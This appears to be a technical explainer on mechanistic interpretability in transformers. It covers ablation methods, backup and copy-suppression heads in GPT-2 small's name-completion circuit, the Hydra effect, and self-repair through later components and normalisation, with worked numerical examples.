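# Ghost circuits and residual activations: do discarded computations leave measurable traces in transformers?

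## What counts as a discarded path, and what counts as a trace

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts compute. Much of this work studies transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Researchers studying transformers soon find computations that seem to make no difference to the answer, such as a part that does nothing on most sentences, a signal that a later layer cancels, or a mechanism from early in training that the finished model no longer relies on. They also produce such computations deliberately when they switch a part off to learn what it did. Do these computations leave anything measurable behind, and if so, does it still affect the output? These two questions are easy to confuse, but they can have different answers.

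"Ghost circuit" is not an established technical term. The nearest published phrase, "ghost heads" in *Ghost Heads Across Training*, refers more narrowly to attention heads on which two ways of scoring the same test disagree. "Residual activations" does have an established meaning. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses it to refer to the ordinary running state of a transformer, not to leftovers. A plainer term is *discarded path*, meaning a computation that an experimenter has disabled, that is idle on the current input, that later layers overrule, or that later training has replaced or suppressed.

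### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. At each position, a transformer starts with the token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that represents the token, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many interpretability studies, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

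Heads and MLPs do not replace the vector. Each one computes an output from it and adds that output back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the *residual stream*. If z is the stream, a the summed output of a layer's heads and m the output of its MLP, then after layer l

zₗ = zₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

After the last layer, the model rescales the total (normalisation) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a *logit*. Tokens with higher logits have higher probabilities.

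Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so information stays there until a later layer deletes it by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this, and they suspect the reason is crowding. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has.

A *component* is anything that adds its output to the stream, such as a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. A *circuit* is a subset of components and connections that researchers consider responsible for some behaviour. The standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who gave GPT-2 unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and traced the completion "Mary" to a circuit of attention heads. They scored the model by its *logit difference*,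 here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. Researchers tend to prefer the difference to a single logit because it cancels the effect of any component that raises both names equally, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*.

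### Switching parts off and swapping their outputs

*Ablation* means replacing a component's output during a run and letting the rest of the model carry on. The replacement can be of several kinds:

- Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros. This is simple but arbitrary, since later layers may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over some set of inputs. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, which wipes out *which* name a head carries and keeps the fact that it carries a name.
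- Resample ablation puts in the component's output from one other input, say a sentence about Alice and Bob.

Mean and resample ablation therefore remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs and keep whatever is constant, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, so what an ablation shows can depend on the replacement. Mean ablation can also replace a head's output with a value the head never produces. For example, if the head's outputs lie on a circle, their mean is the centre.

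*Activation patching* is the same kind of swap, but researchers use it to find where a particular piece of information sits. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which one saves an activation from a run on "The Louvre is in", inserts it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". Inserting a clean activation into a corrupted run, as here, tests whether that activation is sufficient for the behaviour, while inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the original was necessary. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, corrupting just one changes nothing. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is incapable of the behaviour.

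We can also measure how much a component matters in two ways. Its *direct effect* is what its output adds to an answer's score without passing through any later component. Its *total effect* is the change in the output when we alter the component and recompute everything after it. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) describe a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, whose ablation lowers that logit by only 0.2. They use the term *self-repair* for the way later computation makes up the other 0.3.

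Finally, a *probe* is a small classifier, separate from the model, that researchers train to predict some property from the model's activations, such as whether the statement in the prompt is true. A probe can show that a property correlates with an activation, but to learn whether the property affects the next token, researchers have to change the activation and see how the model's prediction changes. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) draws this distinction between classical and causal probing.

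### Ways for a path to be discarded

Ablating an attention head leaves its weights unchanged. The head may still compute its attention pattern, but its output doesn't reach the rest of the model. In the next unmodified run, the head works normally again.

A path can be idle without an experimenter intervening. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head, its attention has to go somewhere. In many heads it goes to the marker at the start of the sequence. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing such heads from Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 models had a negligible effect on accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. These heads are therefore idle on MMLU, though they could still matter on other text.

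An overruled path writes to the residual stream, and a later component counteracts its output. McGrath and colleagues saw late MLP layers whose negative contribution shrank when they ablated an attention layer with a strong positive one, as one would expect if those MLPs were partly cancelling the attention layer's output. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found heads that lower the score of the name they attend to. Such a path is active, but someone looking only at the final answer would miss it.

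Training can also discard a path, in which case the comparison is between versions of a model. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) follows heads that start out continuing repeated sequences (induction heads) and lose that role as they take up another. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), the algorithm for a task stays the same while the heads that implement it change. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) has a particularly clean test on a small two-layer transformer, which holds the second layer's activations at their normal values and cuts only the direct route from first-layer heads to the output. The cut hurts the model's predictions early in training but no longer does towards the end. It is harder to tell whether the old mechanism is still somewhere in the final weights, because there may be no input left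 that activates it.

### Readable, active and latent

A "trace" can mean any of three things. A *readable trace* is information about a discarded path that can be decoded from activations, weights or outputs, whether or not the model uses it. *Active influence* is an effect of the path on the current model's output, and demonstrating it requires intervening on the path. *Latent influence* is an effect that appears only after something else changes, such as when another component is removed or the model is trained further. The best-known example is the *backup head*, an attention head that has little effect in the intact model but a much larger one after another head is removed.

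Recent experiments give good reason not to assume that information is active just because it is readable. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) prompted Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and studied a truth probe on its activations. They broke the activations down into a dictionary of 16,384 features and ranked the features twice, by how closely they align with the probe and by how sensitive the model's True/False margin is to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features from this overlap flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading nearly five times as much as removing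 the overlapping ones.

The gap narrows on held-out statements, to 12.2% against 8.5%, with random features still at 1%. The probe-only features therefore have some effect. Because the study also covers only one probe on one model, it supports only the moderate conclusion that the features a probe uses are a poor guide to the features the model uses.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, reports a starker separation across the Pythia models, which have published checkpoints from throughout training. At all six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, a probe could read the target variable almost perfectly by training step 1,000. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and compared the effect on the answer with that of adding random directions. The effects were indistinguishable in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four others, all early in training, adding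 the probe's direction made the answer worse.

The variable may be little more than a surface property of the prompt, since it is almost perfectly readable after 1,000 steps, when the larger models' own answers are still close to chance. Xun also deliberately used the weakest form of intervention, adding along a single direction at a single site. The null result therefore shows that a readable direction won't necessarily steer the model, but not that the model ignores the variable.

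Conversely, a component can change the answer without any probe detecting it, because a probe finds only the property it was trained to find, in a form its classifier can detect. The logit lens, a related method that applies the unembedding to intermediate activations, has the same limitation. Rai and colleagues describe work in which it missed information in some directions of the residual stream, including how a model keeps the outputs of irrelevant components out of its prediction.

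Latent influence is even harder to identify, because it is defined relative to a particular change. A backup head can look just like an idle head until someone removes the specific head it backs up. Decoding the right name from the backup head's output would not show what it would do in an altered run. A large active influence does not imply a latent one either, because a component may already be doing all it can.

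### A sum of three components

One point about ablation follows from logic alone, and an invented example can show it. Components A, B and C run in that order, and each number is the amount a component adds directly to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", with the normalisation held fixed.

| Run | A | B | C | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
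| A set to zero, B and C frozen | 0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| A set to zero, B and C recomputed | 0 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

A has a direct effect of 2.0, but ablating it lowers the total by only 0.8. Self-repair makes up the other 1.2. B supplies 0.8 of that by writing more strongly when A is ablated, as a backup head would, and C supplies 0.4 by suppressing the answer less. C is a *counterweight*, a downstream component whose contribution moves in the opposite direction to an upstream signal.

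None of the surviving 1.7 preference for "Mary" comes from A, because a component affects the rest of a run only through its output, and in this run A's output is zero. This requires the experimenter to have overwritten A at every token position. If the ablation covers only the last position, later heads can still pick up what A wrote at earlier ones. The preference can come from other components, as in the table, or from earlier copies of the information, since the embedding of "Mary" is still in the stream at its own position and B may read from the same place that A did. Normalisation can also contribute, because removing A's output usually shortens the final vector and the rescaling then enlarges what is left. A nonzero replacement value can contribute too. If the experimenter had used the mean, and A's average output had been worth 0.3, then 0.3 of the result would have come from the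 substitute.

This applies only to the run in question. B was trained alongside A and might never have learned to compensate without it. Ablating A in the finished model cannot establish whether it would have.

The same logic applies to readable traces. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) describes an experiment on Llama-3.1-70B in which 130 heads that respond to repetition looked like the source of an abstract-pattern signal in other, mostly later heads. Removing all 130 lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, but a classifier still identified the pattern from the other heads' outputs every time, so the signal it detected was not a remnant of the missing outputs. Either the 130 heads had never supplied the signal or other components could supply it without them, and the classifier's score alone can't show which.

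## Backup heads in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit

The best-documented case of latent influence comes from the sentences about Mary and John. When Wang and colleagues ablated the three heads that contribute most to the output "Mary", GPT-2 small still predicted "Mary" almost as strongly as before, because the outputs of other heads changed. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the first known example of self-repair.

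### How the circuit picks a name

Wang and colleagues call the task *indirect object identification*, or IOI. Each sentence names two people, repeats one as the subject (John, in the example), and stops just before the other, the indirect object (Mary). A model can complete it by listing the names, dropping the repeated one and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and traced the answer back from the output to 26 of the model's 144 heads.

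Their main tool was *path patching*. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. They did this only along a chosen route, such as the direct one to the logits, and held the other heads at their original values. A large drop in the logit difference meant the route mattered.

Heads take their numbers from their layer and their place in it, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. The early part of the circuit registers that "John" has occurred before, and later heads use this to turn attention away from "John". The last stage works at the final token and has three kinds of head:

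- *Name movers* (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues used the heads' weights to compute what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head.
- *Negative name movers* (10.7 and 11.10) are the heads, already mentioned, that lower the score of the name they attend to.
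- *Backup name movers* are eight heads that take over much of the copying once the three name movers are gone.

### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They ablated all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any copies, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching on the ablated model then gave a different list of contributors. The negative heads pushed less strongly against "Mary", and head 10.7 now pushed slightly toward it. Heads that had made small positive contributions were now the main contributors.

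Wang and colleagues classed eight heads as backups because they belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2% after the ablation, a choice they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favors "John", and one attends to the second "John".

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the redundancy more closely, using zero ablation and a single sentence template on which the intact model's logit difference is 2.57. The table gives the total fall in that difference from ablating heads one at a time and adding up the effects, and the fall from ablating the same heads together.

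| Heads ablated | Separate effects, summed | Effect together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone does little damage. Removing both does 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects, whereas for random sets of the same size the combined damage is roughly equal to the sum. Removing all eleven heads still leaves about half of the original difference, so the name movers and their labelled backups are not the only sources of the preference for "Mary".

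The labelled backups account for only about half of the compensation, measured by direct effects on the logit difference. In the intact model, the name movers add 2.52, the backups add 0.57, and the other 133 heads, which include the two negative heads, together subtract 0.77. With the name movers ablated, the backups add 1.68 and the other 133 heads add 0.39, so the backups have gained 1.11 and the others 1.16.

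As in the invented example with A, B and C, the backup heads can take over without any remnant of the ablated output, because they can read the name at its own position. Even in the intact model, 19% of their attention from the final token goes to "Mary", compared with 3% for other heads.

### Copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues explained why a negative head has a weaker effect when a different head is removed. They studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text, where its main function is what they call *copy suppression*. Suppose the text so far is "All's fair in love and", and earlier layers predict that "love" will appear again. Head 10.7 then attends back to the first "love" and lowers the score of "love" as the next word, which leaves more probability for "war".

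The head's weights fit this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token would make that token one of the ten that the head suppresses most. For 95.7% of tokens, a prediction of the token makes the head attend to that token more than to any other. When McDougall and colleagues ablated everything in the head except these two behaviours, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

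So the head's attention depends on what earlier layers predict. In the IOI task, the name movers write "Mary", which draws the negative heads' attention to "Mary", and the negative heads then lower its score. Without the name movers, the negative heads have less of a prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing only the signal that the negative heads receive from the name movers, using sentences with unrelated names. The negative heads' extra attention to "Mary" over "John" fell to 0.08 for 10.7 and to almost nothing for 11.10, so both heads are counterweights in the sense introduced earlier.

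To find how much of the self-repair this explains, McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured how far each later head's direct contribution rose. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total rise. They also compensate for each other, since ablating head 10.7 leaves head 11.10 more of the prediction to suppress.

A prediction of "Mary" makes a negative head attend to "Mary" more and a backup head attend to it less. Negative heads lower the score of the name they attend to and backup heads raise it, so when the name movers are removed, both changes in attention push up the score of "Mary". McDougall and colleagues also found this opposition in the weights, by computing how a name mover's output for each of 141 names would change the later heads' attention to that name.

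It is less clear which part of the name movers' output suppresses the backup heads. Deleting the direction that raises the logit of "Mary" from the signal the backups receive made little difference to most of them. Even for the negative heads, that direction is only part of the explanation.

Researchers also don't know why training produced the backups. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network and so rewards redundancy. McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, but this doesn't settle where backup heads come from.

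### A backup and an idle unit can look the same

A small invented model shows why backups are hard to find. Let its output be y = a + b, where a = 1 and b = max(0, 1 − a). A third unit, n, also feeds into y but always outputs zero. The table uses zero ablation.

| Ablated | a | b | n | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| n | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
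| a and b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a and n | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b and n | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the intact model, b and n both output zero, and ablating either one leaves y at 1. A small change to either output would also change y by the same amount. After a is ablated, ablating b lowers y from 1 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect. Ablating a alone doesn't reveal its contribution either, because b fully compensates, making a's total effect 0 even though its direct effect is 1.

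Gong and colleagues prove a general version of this point. In their construction, the backup has the same activation as an irrelevant unit, but it doesn't affect the output while the primary signal is present. No score based on a unit's activation, its derivative and its single-ablation effect in the intact model can distinguish the backup from the irrelevant unit. The proof covers only those three measurements. Someone who read the formula for b, or watched b while a varied, would see the difference.

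### Conditional co-ablation

As a remedy, Gong and colleagues propose *conditional co-ablation*, which measures every head twice, once with the suspected main heads in place and once without them. The model's logits are z(M) when the set M is ablated and z(∅) when the model is intact.

1. Choose the primary set S, here the three name movers.
2. For each other head u, ablate it alone and record the change in the logits, δ(u) = z(∅) − z(u).
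3. Ablate S, then ablate S and u together, and record the change that u makes in the damaged model, δ(u | S) = z(S) − z(S, u).
4. Turn each change into a single size, E, and subtract: score(u) = E(δ(u | S)) − E(δ(u)).
5. Rank the heads from the highest score to the lowest.

We need the size E because each δ has an entry for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. E is the variance of those entries, weighted by the probability the intact model gives each token and averaged over prompts. Raising every logit by the same amount changes neither the probabilities nor the variance. The toy model has only one output, so we can square the change instead. Unit b then scores 1² − 0² = 1 and n scores 0. A head that matters equally in both conditions also scores 0, because the subtraction removes the importance it already had.

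The comparison also captures every way in which a head's effect depends on the removed set. Call the *interaction* of a group of units the part of their joint effect that the effects of its smaller subgroups don't account for. In the toy model the joint effect of a and b is 1 and each separate effect is 0, so their interaction is I(a, b) = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Now let the removed set contain two heads, s and t. Ablating s, t and u together has the effect

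I(s) + I(t) + I(u) + I(s, t) + I(s, u) + I(t, u) + I(s, t, u)

and ablating only s and t has the effect I(s) + I(t) + I(s, t). The difference between them is δ(u | S):

δ(u | S) = I(u) + I(s, u) + I(t, u) + I(s, t, u)

I(u) equals δ(u), so subtracting δ(u) leaves the sum of all interactions between u and the removed heads. This works for any number of removed heads. With three name movers and 141 candidates, the method needs 283 ablated evaluations. Measuring only the pairwise interactions would take 567 and would miss the three-way and four-way terms.

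This identity holds for the changes in the logits, before step 4 turns them into sizes. The final score equals the size of the summed interactions only if the head has no effect in the intact model. Interactions that push the logits in opposite directions can cancel in the sum.

### Recovering the eight backups

Gong and colleagues checked the ranking against the eight heads that Wang and colleagues had labelled as backups, with AUC as the main measure. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would score about 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

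| Score used to rank the heads | Needs the name movers ablated? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | No | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based importance score | No | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head after the name movers are gone | Yes | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Yes | 0.941 |
| Activity that rises and falls with the name movers' | No | 0.93 |
| Attention from the final token to the correct name | No | 0.96 |

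The first four rows support the method. Importance in the intact model predicts the backups poorly, importance in the damaged model predicts them somewhat better, and the difference between the two predicts them much better. Taking the same difference with a gradient-based score gives 0.938, so the gain comes mainly from comparing the two conditions and much less from how size is measured.

The last two rows show that real backups differ from unit b, which is undetectable until a is removed. In the intact model, real backups already attend to the right name, and their activity varies with that of the name movers. They therefore leave a trace that someone who knows what to look for can find without ablating anything, even though their influence is small. The best result for scores that measure *importance* in the intact model is 0.665, but other measurements of the intact model do far better.

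The AUC also makes the ranking look more accurate than it is. With only eight backups among 141 candidates, a method can score above 0.9 and still rank many non-backup heads near the top. Four of the labelled backups rank in the top eight, and about six rank in the top 20.

Gong and colleagues tested whether removing any three important heads would produce the same ranking. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in how much their removal damaged the task and in how far it shifted the output. Conditional co-ablation with these sets recovered the backups with an AUC of 0.40 ± 0.13, no better than chance. The signal also remained when the model's normalisation was held fixed, with the AUC for the name movers rising to 0.983.

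Testing conditional co-ablation against the labelled backups could also be circular, because Wang and colleagues found those heads by ablating the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built another reference set from the intact model alone, choosing heads that attend to and copy the correct name but contribute little to the output. This gave five heads, three of them on the original list, and conditional co-ablation recovered the five with an AUC of 0.983. The set is small, but the result makes it unlikely that the method merely reproduces how the original labels were made.

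### Do the selected heads carry the repair?

Gong and colleagues used a *freezing test* to check whether the heads actually compensate, since a good ranking doesn't prove that they do. They ablated the name movers and fixed the outputs of chosen heads at their values from the intact model. Those heads still made their normal contribution but could no longer respond to the ablation, so any further fall in the logit difference measures how much their response had compensated for it.

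Freezing the eight labelled backups caused a drop of 0.57 ± 0.09. This is about half of the earlier 1.11 increase in their direct contribution, presumably because other heads again compensated for part of the drop. Freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation caused a drop of 0.90 ± 0.07, compared with 0.27 ± 0.37 for eight random heads. The response of the selected heads therefore does preserve the answer.

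This doesn't show that they are all backups. Freezing the eight heads ranked highest by the best gradient-based score lowered the logit difference even more, by 1.36, although none of them were labelled backups. This may be because the set includes negative heads. A negative head frozen at its intact output can't reduce its suppression of "Mary" when the name movers are removed, so the logit difference falls. The freezing test can't distinguish this drop from one caused by stopping a backup from taking over.

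Another check is whether the selected heads fill the gap in the circuit. Wang and colleagues had already explained why matching the intact model isn't enough. If a model has two identical sub-circuits that can each produce the answer, a researcher who finds only one can match the intact model's behavior but can't explain why the model still answers after that one is ablated. They therefore compared their circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. The intact circuit reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference, but when they searched for removals that would make the circuit and model diverge, they found differences as large as 3.09, close to the intact model's logit difference of 3.56.

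Gong and colleagues apply this idea to one case, the removal of the three name movers. They measure how much this lowers the logit difference in the full model and in the circuit, and call the gap between the two drops the *incompleteness*. The circuit's incompleteness is 0.47 without the backups, 0.24 with the eight heads from conditional co-ablation added, and 0.50 with eight random heads added instead. The documented circuit's incompleteness is 0.30.

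The lowest figure, 0.18, comes from adding the eight heads with the largest effect in the damaged model, and only one of those is a labelled backup, so a circuit can evidently respond by the right amount with the wrong heads in it. Gong and colleagues therefore also removed each set of eight together with the name movers and compared the result with removing the labelled backups. The logit difference was off by an average of 0.99 for conditional co-ablation, 1.24 for random heads and 1.71 for the heads with the largest effect in the damaged model. An error of 0.99 is large beside the intact difference of 2.57 and not much better than random, although Gong and colleagues call the match close. Conditional co-ablation does better on the full next-token distribution, where its divergence from the target is 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random heads.

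### Other circuits and other models

The evidence beyond the name movers is weaker. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues removed four groups of heads, each under three forms of prompt, and compared each remaining head's score with the repair that the freezing test attributed to it. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. The score carries some information about repair in general but predicts little for most heads.

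The method was also tested on eight other models with between 160 million and 8 billion parameters, including versions of Pythia, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. The four strongest induction heads in each model served as the primary set. These were ablated along with the ten highest-ranked heads, and the damage was compared with that from ablating ten random heads. Ablating the selected heads did more damage in all eight models, by factors of 1.9 to 22.

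This shows that the method picks heads that matter, but not that those heads are backups. Ablating heads that are already important in the intact model would also do a lot of damage, and the best gradient-based score for the intact model did about as well, with an average factor of 6.9 against 6.7. Conditional co-ablation's large advantage on the IOI backups did not carry over to this test.

A full test would need a list of labelled backup heads, which exists only for one task in GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. The researchers who made that list used a cut-off they called arbitrary, so some heads that count as errors because they are not on it may be real backups.

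The method also requires the analyst to supply the set of primary heads. This set can be incomplete, since a single name mover is enough for an AUC of 0.94. Including unrelated heads does more harm. Adding one to the three name movers lowers the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowers it to 0.74. Finding the primary heads is a separate problem, and self-repair makes it harder.

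## Self-repair on ordinary text

Researchers discovered backup heads and copy suppression in one small model completing one kind of sentence. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a far larger model recalling facts, and Rushing and Nanda found it on ordinary text when they removed one head at a time.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 incomplete factual statements from the Counterfact dataset, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". They compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top-ranked token with its total effect on that logit. They measured an attention layer's total effect by replacing its entire output at the final token with its output on each of 15 other prompts.

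Ablating a layer should lower the top token's logit by at least the layer's direct effect, because later layers also lose whatever they would have read from it. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured the direct effect of every later layer with and without the ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 raised the top token's logit more than it had without the ablation, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. They called this compensation the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The late MLP layers also suppressed the top token less.

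These responses are strongest at middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The deeper the ablated layer, the more of the compensation came from the MLPs, and at layer 23 of 32 almost all of it did. The 70% therefore includes both one layer taking over from another and reduced suppression, in proportions that depend on depth.

DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so backup behavior doesn't require dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected as a cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training itself may occasionally break components, which would reward redundancy as dropout does.

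### Removing one head at a time

An attention layer contains many heads, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single heads on text from the Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models. For each token they looked at the logit of the correct next token and computed

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the measured change in that logit, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, with the normalisation held at its original value. Rushing and Nanda used resample ablation with unrelated text, which leaves the head with a direct effect near zero, so ΔDE is roughly minus the original direct effect. If nothing compensates, the two changes are equal and self-repair is zero. If removing a helpful head lowers the logit by more than the head's direct effect, self-repair is negative, which they treat as damage to later components.

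The main experiment ablated each head of Pythia-1B in turn on one million tokens. For many heads, the average loss from ablation was smaller than the head's direct effect. The same was true in other Pythia sizes, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. A typical head has a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so noise can hide its main role in an average over all tokens. The experiment therefore also measured repair on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest, and many heads in later layers showed repair there too.

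The repair is usually partial, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that researchers looking for circuits tend to find them even when their importance is badly underestimated. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be misclassified.

Self-repair also varies widely between tokens, which averages obscure. When Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for heads in Pythia-410M, the same head might show almost no repair on one token and too much on another, where removing a head that had supported the correct token raised that token's logit. For one head with large direct effects, the direct effect hardly predicted the loss. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

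### Repair by rescaling

Pythia-1B runs the attention heads and the MLP of each layer in parallel, so a head in the last layer has no later head or MLP that could respond to its removal. Some last-layer heads still showed self-repair. Only the final normalisation could have caused it, by dividing the residual stream by a scale S proportional to the stream's length.

Let r be the final stream and L the direction that the unembedding reads for the correct token. The intact logit is r · L / S. Rushing and Nanda derive the effect of ablating a last-layer head as follows:

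1. The ablation changes the head's output by ΔH. The stream becomes r + ΔH, and its scale becomes S′.
2. The new logit is (r · L + ΔH · L) / S′.
3. By definition r · L = S × logit. Since the direct effect uses the original scale, ΔH · L = S × ΔDE.
4. The new logit is therefore (S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE).
5. Subtracting the original logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If the ablation leaves the scale unchanged, the first term is zero and the loss equals the direct effect. If the ablation reduces the stream's norm, S/S′ is greater than 1 and normalization scales up everything still in the stream.

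If the logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no component has responded. The amplification is small, but it acts on the whole logit, which is usually much larger than one head's contribution.

A slightly larger change in scale can completely hide the ablation's effect on the logit. If the stream becomes 5% shorter, S/S′ is about 1.053, the two terms cancel and the logit stays at 10. Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation of one last-layer head in Pythia-160M shortened the stream by about 5%. On some tokens, the ablation raised the correct logit even though the head had been supporting it, so overcorrection doesn't require an overactive backup.

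The stream gets shorter because a head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream, especially when the head strongly supports the correct token and other components do too. A replacement taken from unrelated text would not be expected to point that way. For another Pythia-160M head, S/S′ was greater than 1 on 90.66% of its top 2% of tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. The measured amount of self-repair can therefore depend on the choice of ablation. Rushing and Nanda recommend either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

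Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may explain about 30% of self-repair. They added up the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLPs, attributed the rest of the repair to normalisation, and divided this remainder by the ablated head's direct effect. They then limited each token's result to between 0% and 100% and averaged the results. The 30% is therefore a share of the *direct effect*, although the paper elsewhere describes it as a share of the repair. In the example above, normalisation restores 0.19, which is 38% of the direct effect but all of the repair. Without the limits, extreme values dominate the average, and Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as only a rough indication.

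Normalisation also matters much less in some other settings. When Gong and colleagues held it fixed in GPT-2 small, about 80% of the increase in the backup heads' ablation effect remained. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four newer instruction-tuned models judging true and false statements, and attribute at most 4.5% of the response they audited to normalisation. They swapped neuron activations between paired statements, which does not necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream as deleting a head does.

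### Erasure and anti-erasure

Counterweights, such as the copy-suppressing heads in GPT-2 small, also produce self-repair. Researchers call the cancelling they normally do *erasure*, and Rushing and Nanda call its loss after an ablation *anti-erasure*. Suppose component P adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later component N reads P's output and subtracts 0.7. Ablating P also removes N's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the formula gives 0.7 of self-repair.

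This works only if N responds to P. If a third component drives both, N still subtracts 0.7 after P is removed, and the logit falls by the full 1.0. Opposite contributions in an intact run therefore do not by themselves establish erasure.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show that erasure and backup can give the same ablation result through different mechanisms. In the erasure version, a later component always cancels the signal, so the output is zero. In the backup version, a replacement supplies the missing value, as unit b did for unit a in the earlier example. Ablating the signal leaves the output unchanged in both versions. But a backup's influence is latent in the intact model, whereas a counterweight's influence is active there and disappears with its target. Rescaling requires neither a backup nor a counterweight.

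In real models, Rushing and Nanda traced anti-erasure to individual MLP neurons. They ablated a Pythia-160M head just before the final MLP layer, took the tokens where that layer compensated most, and found the neuron that contributed most to the repair on each one. That neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation, even though the layer as a whole almost always raised that logit.

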